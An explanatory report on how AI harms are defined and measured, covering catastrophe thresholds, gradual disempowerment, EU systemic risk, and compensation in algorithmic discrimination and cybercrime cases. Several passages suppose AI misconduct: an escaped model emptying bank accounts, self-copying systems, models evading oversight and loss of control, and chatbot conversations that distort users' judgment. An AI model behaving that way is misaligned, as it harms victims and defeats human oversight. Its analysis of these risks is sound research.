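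A threshold that pairs deaths with a dollar loss can mislead someone who uses it to rank harms, even if nobody meant the pairing to put a price on life. A loss of $110 billion and the deaths of 1.1 million people both reach the top level of the MIT rubric, but at the Department of Transportation's value per death, the deaths would amount to $15.6 trillion. SB 53 has a smaller problem of the same kind because it counts a serious injury the same as a death. Either 51 serious injuries or 51 deaths meets its threshold, though the department's values put the injuries at about $76 million and the deaths at about $724 million. The difference matters little for a law that imposes the same duties whichever harm meets the threshold, but it would matter a great deal to a company deciding which of the two risks to reduce first.

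The differences between the definitions also weaken the claim that the severity of these events is beyond dispute. Fifty-one deaths from one incident could count as catastrophic under California's definition but only as Substantial, the third of five levels, on the MIT rubric. People can agree that 51 deaths are terrible and still disagree about whether the special rules should start there. Choosing a number sets where the rules start, but it doesn't show that the number is right.

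### What the words "single incident" leave out

Suppose AI-assisted theft causes 10,000 separate losses of $1 million each in a year. The total is $10 billion, ten times California's property threshold. But the threshold applies to each theft separately, so no number of thefts this size would meet it.

Deaths can accumulate in the same way. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 600 people a year, one at a time, the cost would be $8.5 billion, based on the value of a statistical life. These deaths would fall outside the laws' definition because no single incident would involve more than 50 people and because bad advice is not among the three kinds of conduct the laws cover.

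In cybercrime, many small losses add up to a very large total. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites the 859,532 complaints the FBI received in 2024, which reported $16.6 billion in losses. That is about $19,300 per complaint, so it would take roughly 52,000 average complaints to reach $1 billion. The paper also uses an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

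Anterola and colleagues measure misuse by expected harm over a year instead of by the largest event. For each type of attack, they calculate:

Expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. In their main calculations, AI increases the number of attempts and, for some types of attack, the chance of success, but not the harm from each successful attack. If AI raised the number of successful attacks by 10% in this way, it would add about $50 billion to the worldwide total, and a developer looking only for billion-dollar incidents could miss nearly all of it.

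Neither statute defines "incident", which leaves some room for argument. If one escaped model emptied 10,000 bank accounts in an hour, a court might well call that a single incident, but the answer would be less obvious if the model took six months and used a different method each time. The July 2025 draft of SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed, would have covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Lawmakers had removed "scheme" and "course of conduct" by September. In its later analysis, the committee wrote that they had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, and listed tighter definitions among the changes.

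Defenders of the narrower wording can reasonably reply that almost any widely used technology contributes to more than $1 billion of harm if someone adds up enough separate events. Criminals use email in a large share of frauds, but few people would call each email provider a catastrophic risk. A law that counted every loss would cover ordinary products and lose the focus that justified the threshold. People also have time to respond to harms that accumulate. Banks and police can act after the first hundred thefts, while there may be no second chance to stop a pandemic.

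The objection about email is right about raw totals, but it is weaker against a rule that counts only the harm AI adds, as Anterola and colleagues do, because such a rule would leave out fraud that would have happened anyway. However, it would be much harder to tell when the threshold had been crossed. Nobody can observe how much crime there would have been without a model, and Anterola and colleagues describe their own inputs as illustrative assumptions. A company and a regulator could each choose plausible numbers and reach opposite conclusions, and thresholds are meant to prevent such disputes.

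The argument about time works for harms that victims notice. Bank customers see that their money has gone, and the bank can look for a pattern. The argument fails when each loss is too small to notice or too hard to trace, as with patients who may develop cancer because their doctor came to rely on software. The thousandth such loss may attract no more attention than the first. AI can also shorten the time available to respond, because a system that runs many copies of itself could attempt 10,000 thefts before anyone investigates one.

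Restoring the words "scheme, or course of conduct" would cover some of these cases without requiring anyone to estimate what would have happened without AI. Thousands of thefts by one escaped model, even 10,000 of them, would probably count together because they share a source and a method. But if 10,000 customers each lost $1 million by following the same model's bad advice, their losses probably would not count together, since advice isn't on the list of dangerous conduct and no one was carrying out a scheme.

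## The case for measuring lasting damage to society

Under California's threshold, a $2 billion loss of property is equally catastrophic whether the victims recover within a year or never. Some researchers think the most severe harms are those a society can't undo, and that these can build up without any event large enough to cross a threshold. For example, a country can rebuild a bombed power station, but citizens who gradually lose the ability to remove a bad government may never regain it.

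### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Most writers on AI have pictured a sudden disaster, and the philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this view the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until a triggering event causes it to collapse permanently.

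In the decisive version, one superintelligent system does the damage, reaching almost everything through connected infrastructure with no effective check. The familiar example is an AI told to make paperclips that takes over the world's resources to make more of them. In the accumulative version, many AI systems each damage one part of society, such as the job market or the news. The damage spreads to other parts, and society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is harder to repair.

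Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals control networks of insecure household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate.

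Suppose a cyberattack would cost a healthy society $50 billion, but would cost a society weakened by earlier damage $5 trillion. Someone who graded only the attack would miss why it was so destructive. If there is a 2% chance of such an attack each year, the earlier damage adds $99 billion a year to expected harm, even if none of it looked serious when it happened.

Civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that damage can spread around the world, but most economies recovered, and the accumulative hypothesis depends on the damage being permanent.

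### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path to permanent loss that doesn't need a triggering event. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly by steering them, through voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labor and thought.
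3. If AI replaces that labor and thought, people will find it harder to steer the systems, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system can worsen the others. A company can spend its profits on lobbying for rules that increase its profits.
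6. If all the systems drift together, people will end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Most of the argument depends on the need for human labor. Someone can buy a coffee because other people are paid to grow, ship and brew it, and because the buyer earns money too. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers. If AI did the work, that money would by default stop reaching them. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would also depend less on its citizens, as governments with large oil revenues do now. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, praises the related point that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, but that AI could remove this limit.

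People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose an economy grows from $100 trillion a year to $1,000 trillion, and the spending that people control grows from $95 trillion to $200 trillion. People control about twice as much spending as before, but their share of the total has fallen from 95% to 20%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

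Almost none of this would create financial exposure. A company that lawfully replaces its workers with AI usually owes them little, and voters can't sue when their government needs them less. There may also be nobody to blame. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that in a gradual loss of control, no single agent causes a single defining event.

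Estimates of social cost could miss the harm too. If economists based them on what people would pay to avoid the harm, the estimates could shrink as the harm grew, because people who had lost their incomes couldn't pay much. Economists could instead ask how much compensation people would demand, but some might refuse any sum for a permanent loss of influence.

One remedy is to tax AI and give the money to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This is a real danger, but it doesn't show that redistribution must fail. Pensioners in many democracies already live largely on state payments, and politicians still compete for their votes.

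### Four things to measure

On this view, a harm should be judged by whether society can reverse it, how fast it arrives, whether it spreads from one system to another, and whether people can still notice and correct it.

Irreversibility should be measured separately from the size of a loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes an index of human agency that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). A low score describes only the present, since an occupied country might score low and later recover. The paper therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. OpenAI's safety framework includes a similar criterion, whether a harm would be irremediable.

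Where a harm has a yearly price, an ordinary cost calculation can include its permanence. If D is the damage in the first year, r the discount rate and g the rate at which the damage grows:

Value today of permanent damage = D ÷ (r − g)

At a discount rate of 5%, damage of $1 billion a year costs about $2.7 billion if it lasts three years and $20 billion if it lasts forever. If permanent damage also grows by 3% a year, it costs $50 billion. If it grows by 5% or more, the total has no limit.

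*Speed* matters mainly relative to the speed of repair. A harm that takes ten years to build up is fast if lawmakers need fifteen years to respond. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will spread faster than regulators can adapt.

*Spread* and *error correction* affect how severe other harms become. Courts, elections and a free press help a society discover its mistakes, so damage to them makes other harms last longer.

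### What EU law counts as a systemic risk

EU law already uses several of these ideas. In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the models.

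The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) questions whether training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for assessing a model's risk.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. CSET says that its safety and security chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. An appendix to the chapter repeats the three parts of the legal definition as "essential characteristics" and adds six "contributing characteristics". Gradual disempowerment would fit four of the six:

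| Contributing characteristic | Meaning | Fits gradual disempowerment? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with models' capabilities or may emerge at the frontier | Yes |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with a model's reach | Yes |
| High velocity | The risk can materialize quickly, perhaps faster than mitigations | Mostly not |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions | Yes |
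| Difficult or impossible to reverse | The changes are permanent, or need extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair | Yes |
| Asymmetric impact | A few actors or events can cause disproportionate damage | Mostly not |

A risk doesn't need all six, so a slow harm can still be systemic. The essential characteristics are a bigger obstacle because they exclude risks that don't depend on the most advanced models, and much of the damage in Kasirzadeh's scenario comes from trading software, surveillance and household devices. The list also omits the loss of a society's ability to notice its mistakes, though the Code elsewhere includes poor transparency and models that evade oversight among its sources of risk.

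The Code requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Gradual disempowerment could fall outside this definition, because citizens could lose control of their institutions even if every model obeyed its owner. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the Code's examples include threats to democratic processes and concentration of power. A developer could therefore study gradual disempowerment under the Code, but could also overlook it.

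The Act also uses irreversibility to classify incidents. A disruption of critical infrastructure is a "serious incident" only if it is both serious and irreversible. An AI failure that shut down a city's water supply for two days might not qualify on that ground, though it would if someone died.

### A parallel from banking

Banks have long measured their own risk with value at risk (VaR). A bank's 99% weekly VaR is the loss that it stays within in 99% of weeks. If X is the bank's loss in a week:

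Probability that X ≤ VaR = 99%

This figure covers only the bank's own losses. Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, propose a measure of what one bank's trouble means for the whole financial system. CoVaR is the system's VaR when a particular bank is in a given state. The main measure, ΔCoVaR, is the difference between two such figures:

ΔCoVaR = system's VaR when the bank's loss equals its own VaR − system's VaR when the bank's loss is at its median

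Adrian and Brunnermeier estimate this from share prices. If β is the number of percentage points by which the system's VaR rises for each extra point the bank loses, then:

ΔCoVaR = β × (bank's VaR − bank's median loss)

Two invented banks show the difference:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own VaR | 10% | 10% |
| Bank's median loss | 0% | 0% |
| β | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| System's VaR in the bank's median week | 5% | 5% |
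| System's VaR when the bank is in distress | 5.5% | 9% |
| ΔCoVaR | 0.5 points | 4 points |

If the system is worth $2 trillion, distress at Bank A raises the system's VaR by $10 billion, and distress at Bank B raises it by $80 billion. A regulator who looked only at the banks' own VaR would treat them as equally risky. In a post for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Adrian and Brunnermeier (2011) showed that VaR and ΔCoVaR were only weakly related across real financial firms at the end of 2006.

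Financial exposure resembles value at risk (VaR) because both measure what one firm might lose. Adrian and Brunnermeier calculate how badly a general crisis would hurt each firm, and warn against confusing that harm with the danger the firm poses to others. A venture capital company may suffer greatly in a crisis, although its own failure would hardly affect anyone else.

Small firms can threaten the financial system as a group even when none does alone, as lenders did in the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. ΔCoVaR reflects this, because if a large bank split into identical smaller ones, each would have the same percentage ΔCoVaR as the original. Ten thousand businesses that rely on one AI model for hiring may be in a similar position. Each has little exposure, but a flaw in the model would affect them all.

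Financial risk also tends to build up in calm periods, when current losses are low. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore built a forecasting version of ΔCoVaR from features such as a firm's size and borrowing. Its value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR observed during the 2007–09 crisis. This is encouraging for efforts to detect slow damage to society early. But the study had weekly data on 1,823 firms spanning up to 42 years, including six recessions, and nobody has comparable data on how well societies govern themselves.

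ΔCoVaR doesn't show causation. Two banks that bought the same bad mortgages could both score high without harming each other. Adrian and Brunnermeier say regulators shouldn't use ΔCoVaR as an explicit target or a guide to setting taxes.

### Whether society pushes back

The banking paper also models feedback, which is central to gradual disempowerment. Suppose a shock costs one group of banks L. Each dollar that group loses costs a second group a dollars, and each dollar the second group loses costs the first b dollars. Once the losses have finished passing back and forth:

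First group's total loss = L ÷ (1 − a × b)

If L is $10 billion and a and b are both 0.5, the total is $13.3 billion. If both are 0.9, it is $52.6 billion. Kulveit and colleagues fear that politics and the economy interact in this way, with companies using wealth to gain political influence and then using that influence to gain more wealth.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group consider only feedback that makes things worse. People also organize, protest and change the rules, and this resistance makes b negative in the formula. If a is 0.5 and b is −0.5, the $10 billion shock shrinks to $8 billion.

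The criticism is too strong in one respect. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way, and Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to fail because companies and countries that refuse to use AI will lose to those that use it. But neither paper measures how strong the resistance would be. The states' lawsuits against OpenAI show that institutions sometimes push back, but not whether they will push back strongly enough.

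### Candidate indicators

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. Most would need data that nobody collects consistently, and each could mislead:

| Indicator | Data needed | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labor and capital | National accounts that identify work done by AI | People and AI often produce something together |
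| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Company records of how they reach decisions | A manager may approve everything without checking it |
| Share of widely consumed content made mainly by AI | Audience figures and reliable labels | People edit AI's work, and AI edits theirs |
| Complexity of legislation | Texts of laws over several decades | Laws can become complex without AI |
| Power of voting and other democratic methods to change policy | Long-running surveys matched with policy decisions | Policy may match public opinion because someone manipulated the opinion |

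One indicator already exists for individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgments, or lead the user to hand over decisions that should reflect their own values. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, and two also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The most common severe problem, a distorted view of reality, was a risk in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 100,000 such conversations.

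In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. Users rated these conversations more favorably than average. Satisfied customers rarely sue, so financial exposure would be a poor guide to this harm. Privacy rules restricted the researchers to single conversations, so they mostly measured the potential for harm rather than what users did next. The study also doesn't measure people's influence over their government, which they can lack even when they think clearly and act on their own values.

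*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formula for someone who relies on an AI adviser:

Disempowerment = what the person could achieve alone − what they can expect to achieve with the adviser

The paper measures both outcomes against the person's original goals, so the adviser can't lower the score by changing what the person wants. To use the formula, researchers would need to know how similar people fare without the adviser, which gets harder to find out as more people use AI. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines a person's power as the ability to achieve many different goals and combines individual scores into a total. It doesn't examine people's power to affect what others can achieve, which is a large part of politics.

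Researchers also need to distinguish useful help from a loss of influence, a problem that Kulveit and colleagues list as open. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars after getting GPS. The navigator has lost a skill but can still choose where to go. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people in armed forces may not notice small losses of control until they have given up their authority. It suggests tracking the same systems over time, once researchers have agreed on a formal definition of disempowerment.

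### Objections and replies

Critics can say that "meaningful influence" is too vague to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concedes that its index depends on judgments about which forms of influence matter, and that it doesn't settle how influence is divided among people. A country might score high even if a dictator controlled everything. Researchers can ask narrower questions, as Sharma and colleagues did, but then they have to show that the answers bear on society as a whole.

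Some steps of the theory are testable, even though the theory as a whole can seem impossible to disprove. Falling wages would support it, but if wages rose, supporters could say that prosperity was hiding the loss. The third step would look wrong, however, if AI took over most work and governments remained just as responsive to citizens. Irreversibility is much harder to test, because nobody can observe that a society will never recover.

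Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that accumulated effects are too complex to predict. Kasirzadeh replies that taking this complexity seriously helps people decide what to monitor, including critical thresholds and early warning signs. But the paper also lists finding those signs as an unsolved problem, so for now the reply is only a plan for research.

Lasting damage to society also has no agreed unit. Economists can use share prices to add up banks' losses, but nobody knows how much AI-made content is as bad as one rigged election. Supporters can report each indicator separately, as with a severity rubric, but this doesn't rank the harms. Ranking every irreversible harm first would be a bad solution, because it could put the deletion of a family's only photographs above an epidemic that makes a million people ill for a month but may leave no lasting damage.

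Finally, politicians could abuse the idea. A government could call a newspaper or a rival's technology a lasting danger to society, and it might be decades before anyone could prove otherwise. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that giving states more control over culture could weaken democracy. Kasirzadeh would divide the monitoring among bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, which would make it harder for one official to control the results. Those bodies would still have to decide which permanent changes count as damage, since some, such as the eradication of smallpox, are changes hardly anyone would want to reverse.

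## Do payments follow harm? Discrimination and security

Discrimination and cybercrime are useful for checking whether payments are larger where the harm is worse, because courts, governments and police have recorded some of the payments and losses. Several of the cases involve simple software rather than modern AI, but the victims had to take the same steps to get compensation as victims of modern AI would.

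### Applicants rejected by software

iTutorGroup hired Americans to teach English online to students in China. In 2020 its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant discovered this by applying again with a later birth date and getting an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, sued in 2022 and said that more than 200 qualified people had lost a chance of work. In 2023 the company agreed to pay them $365,000 while denying wrongdoing. That is at most about $1,825 each.

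SafeRent sells landlords scores for rental applicants. In 2021 a Massachusetts landlord turned down Mary Louis, a Black woman, because of her score, although she had a voucher that would cover much of her rent. She and other tenants argued that the score hurt Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and ignored vouchers. In November 2024 a judge approved a settlement of about $2.3 million, including $1.1 million for lawyers. SafeRent admitted no fault but agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless outside experts validated a new score.

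The Guardian reported that the SafeRent case covered more than 400 tenants, so each could receive at most about $2,900. Louis rented another apartment for $200 more a month, and $2,900 would cover the difference for just over 14 months. Losing a home is probably worse than losing a chance at a tutoring job, so in these two cases the larger payment may have gone with the worse harm.

*Mobley v. Workday* could affect far more people than either. Workday's software helps employers handle job applications, and some of its features use AI to judge how well an applicant fits a job. Derek Mobley says that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. In May 2025 a federal judge let him invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that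 more than 15,000 have joined.

The plaintiffs now also want nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject those class actions and to break up the age case. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday has paid the applicants no damages.

Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions and each choose whether to switch the AI features on, and that there is no evidence the AI scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It adds that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that used a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that didn't. That comparison proves little, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. The legal question is whether older applicants did worse than younger ones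 as a group. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze this because the data their side obtained contains no ages. If so, the claim could fail even if the discrimination was real.

If Workday paid $1,825 per person, as iTutorGroup did, it would pay about $27 million for 15,000 people and about $9 billion for five million. How many people are paid depends largely on whether the judge lets them sue as a group. If she breaks up the age case, each person will have to continue alone, and few will find it worthwhile.

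Exposure can also change when government policy changes. In September 2025 the EEOC stopped pursuing complaints about practices that unintentionally disadvantage one group. This reduced employers' exposure without changing how their software treats anyone. Private lawsuits such as Mobley's can continue.

### Governments that demanded money back

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. The system divided a person's annual income into equal two-week amounts and compared them with what the person had reported. Someone who had earned A$26,000 in half a year and correctly claimed benefits for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks all year, and to owe money. The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, and collected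 A$751 million of it.

In 2020 the government agreed to refund the money and, later that year, to pay another A$112 million to settle a class action, or about A$260 per person before legal costs. The settlement worked much like interest on the money taken, so it did not compensate people for distress. A royal commission later heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In September 2025, after the commission published evidence about what officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, or about A$1,100 per person if the same 433,000 people share it.

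In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority often demanded that families repay their entire benefit because of a small mistake or a false suspicion, so debts of tens of thousands of euros were common. The government resigned over it in January 2021 and promised every recognized victim at least €30,000, with more for those who could prove larger losses. By late 2025 it had recognized more than 40,000 parents, which puts the minimum cost at €1.2 billion. The Dutch privacy regulator fined the tax authority a total of €6.45 million, about 0.5% of that amount, for its use of personal data.

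| Case | People harmed | What they lost | Compensation | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup | More than 200 | A chance of work | $365,000, agreed 3 years later | At most $1,825 |
| SafeRent | More than 400 | A rental home | $1.2 million after lawyers' fees, about 3 years later | At most $2,900 |
| Workday | Unknown | Possibly a fair chance of work | None so far | – |
| Robodebt | About 433,000 | Money, and in some cases their health or lives | A$1.34 billion including refunds, agreed between 2020 and 2025 | About A$3,100 |
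| Dutch childcare benefits | More than 40,000 | Benefits, savings and sometimes homes | At least €1.2 billion, from 2021 | At least €30,000 |

Financial exposure tracks harm reasonably well when the two countries are compared. Australia paid the equivalent of less than €2,000 per person, while the Netherlands paid at least €30,000, and the Dutch debts were usually much larger. Exposure tracks harm less well within each country. The Dutch minimum is the same for a parent who lost €500 as for one who lost €25,000, and the first Australian settlement paid no more to someone who had become seriously ill from worry.

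In both countries, this money also came only after years of political pressure. In 2015, many Dutch families were already in debt, but a manager estimating the tax authority's financial exposure would probably have put it near zero because courts were still upholding the authority's demands.

### When many employers use the same model

Algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which many organizations make decisions with the same or similar systems. It can make discrimination worse without increasing the number of bad decisions.

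Suppose a qualified person applies to five employers, each using software that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the five programs make unrelated errors, the chance that all five reject this person is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five employers use one model that gives each person the same answer every time, the chance is 20%.

| | Five unrelated programs | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
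| Wrongful rejections | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People rejected by all five employers | About 3 | 2,000 |
| People rejected by none | About 3,300 | 8,000 |

Each employer wrongly rejects 2,000 people in both cases, so if courts awarded the same sum for each rejection, its exposure would be the same. But with the shared model, 2,000 people can't get any of the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this effect with a ratio:

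Homogenization = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems' errors were unrelated

In the example, the ratio is 20% ÷ 0.032%, or 625. Real ratios would be far lower because employers have different jobs to fill and recruiters can overrule the software.

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary rejection by one employer may not seriously wrong anyone, since people can apply elsewhere. In their view, arbitrary rejection becomes a moral problem when the same rule shuts someone out of a large part of the job market. The harm then depends on how many employers use the rule, and no single employer's financial exposure reflects that.

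A shared model can also make hiring worse without bias against any group. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that two firms can make worse hires overall when both use the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate than their own judgment. If the firms judge candidates separately, the second may spot a good candidate the first missed, which is less likely when both work from the same list with the same mistakes.

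Buying from different AI companies may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors on a four-option question would match only a third of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

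Workday denies that it runs a single uniform system. It says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. Judge Rita Lin accepted, at this preliminary stage, that the applicants had plausibly alleged a single policy of using Workday's AI to score or screen people (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Workday had speculated that the group could include "hundreds of millions" of people. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

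Monoculture, in which many employers rely on the same model, can increase financial exposure. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court broke up a class of about 1.5 million women who said that Wal-Mart had paid and promoted them unfairly, because thousands of local managers had made the decisions. The Court indicated that a biased test used on every applicant could have justified a class action. When many employers discriminate in different ways, the victims mostly have to sue separately, but if the employers all rely on one vendor's model, the victims may be able to sue that vendor together. A shared model makes the harm more severe for the people it rejects, but may also make that harm easier to prove.

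### What audits of hiring models have found

An, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested five language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*. They took about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, randomly assigned each one a name that suggested a race and gender, and asked the models to score it. Because the names were random, differences in qualifications can't explain differences in average scores. The models scored women higher than comparable men and Black men lower than comparable white men. If an employer hired everyone above a certain score, these gaps would change a person's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

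Companies have since replaced these models, and the direction of the bias can change. When Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models realistic details, such as the employer's name and an instruction to be highly selective, the models favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. An employer that changes its instructions could therefore change which group it disadvantages without realizing it.

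Human recruiters discriminate too. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fake applications to more than 100 large US companies and found that a distinctively Black name reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The audits of language models found a gap of similar size, so they don't show that AI makes hiring less fair overall.

These gaps are large in total but hard for any one person to prove. Suppose a model reduces one group's chance of an interview from 20% to 18%. If a million people in that group apply, 20,000 of them lose an interview. But the model rejects 820,000 of them, so the chance that the bias caused any one rejection is only 2.4%. Statistics could show that the bias exists, but hardly anyone could show that it had probably affected them. Payment then depends on whether a court will award money based on statistics about the group.

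### Reported and estimated losses from cybercrime

Security at least has regular totals of losses. Anterola and colleagues take their estimate of $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), which gives a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses that victims reported to the FBI rose from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

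The $500 billion is 30 times the FBI's 2024 total mostly because it counts other victims and other kinds of cost. The FBI's figure covers mainly Americans, only those who complained, and mostly money that went to criminals. The estimate is global, tries to include people who never complained, and adds the cost of repairs and prevention. It consists of about $200 billion that individuals lose, $200 billion that businesses and public bodies lose or spend on recovery, and $100 billion that they spend on defense. About $125 billion of the second part is for recovery, which leaves some $275 billion in direct losses. The gap can therefore be broken down roughly as follows:

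| Step | Multiply by | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI for 2024 | – | $16.6 billion |
| Extend from the US to the world, in proportion to GDP | 3.8 | $63 billion |
| Add direct losses that nobody reported | 4.4 | $275 billion |
| Add recovery and defense | 1.8 | $500 billion |

The third row implies that victims report about 23% of the money they lose. Lukosiute and colleagues cite estimates that only 10% to 18% of victims report their losses. Both could be right if people with larger losses are more likely to report them.

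The estimate relies on several guesses. For businesses, it starts from a UK government survey in which 43% of firms had suffered a breach or attack in the past year, 16% of those had suffered real damage, and the worst incident had cost them £8,260 on average. That averages about $726 across all firms. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by three to allow for other incidents, by 1.4 million UK firms, by 1.8 to add the public sector, and by about 32 to cover the world. The result is about $175 billion, which they round up. The factor of three is a guess. Counting only the worst incident would give about $59 billion. The average affected firm suffers roughly 20 attacks a year, and counting each as being as bad as the worst would give about $1.2 trillion.

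For individuals, the estimate uses a 2020 survey of about 10,000 Americans, who lost an average of $49 a year to six kinds of cybercrime. Extending this to all cybercrime requires assuming what share of it these six kinds make up. The paper gives two figures, 30% and 14%, and uses 30%. With 14%, individuals' losses would be about $444 billion instead of $200 billion, and the overall total would be nearly $750 billion, which is still inside the interval.

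Other estimates are higher. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148 billion to online crime in 2025. Cybercrime Magazine's *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats a forecast of $10.5 trillion in global losses for 2025. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that security companies have a commercial reason to publicize large numbers. Anterola and colleagues use the $500 billion only as a rough guide to scale and treat the FBI's total as a lower bound.

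Lukosiute and colleagues concede that their estimates are too uncertain to reveal even a 20% rise caused by AI, which would be about $100 billion a year. Harm of that size could therefore occur without anyone being able to attribute it to AI from the totals, let alone make a developer pay for it.

### Which crimes the reported losses understate most

The FBI's loss totals leave out much more of the harm from some crimes, such as ransomware, than from others. Ransomware attackers lock an organization's files and demand money to release them. The FBI recorded 3,611 ransomware complaints and $32 million in losses in 2025, compared with $8.6 billion in losses from investment fraud. The FBI says its ransomware figure normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and outside help, and that some victims report no loss at all.

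The FBI's ransomware total omits large losses. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth company that processes payments for much of the US health system. UnitedHealth paid them a $22 million ransom, more than the FBI's total for all of 2024, which was about $12.5 million. UnitedHealth put its own costs from the attack that year at about $3.1 billion.

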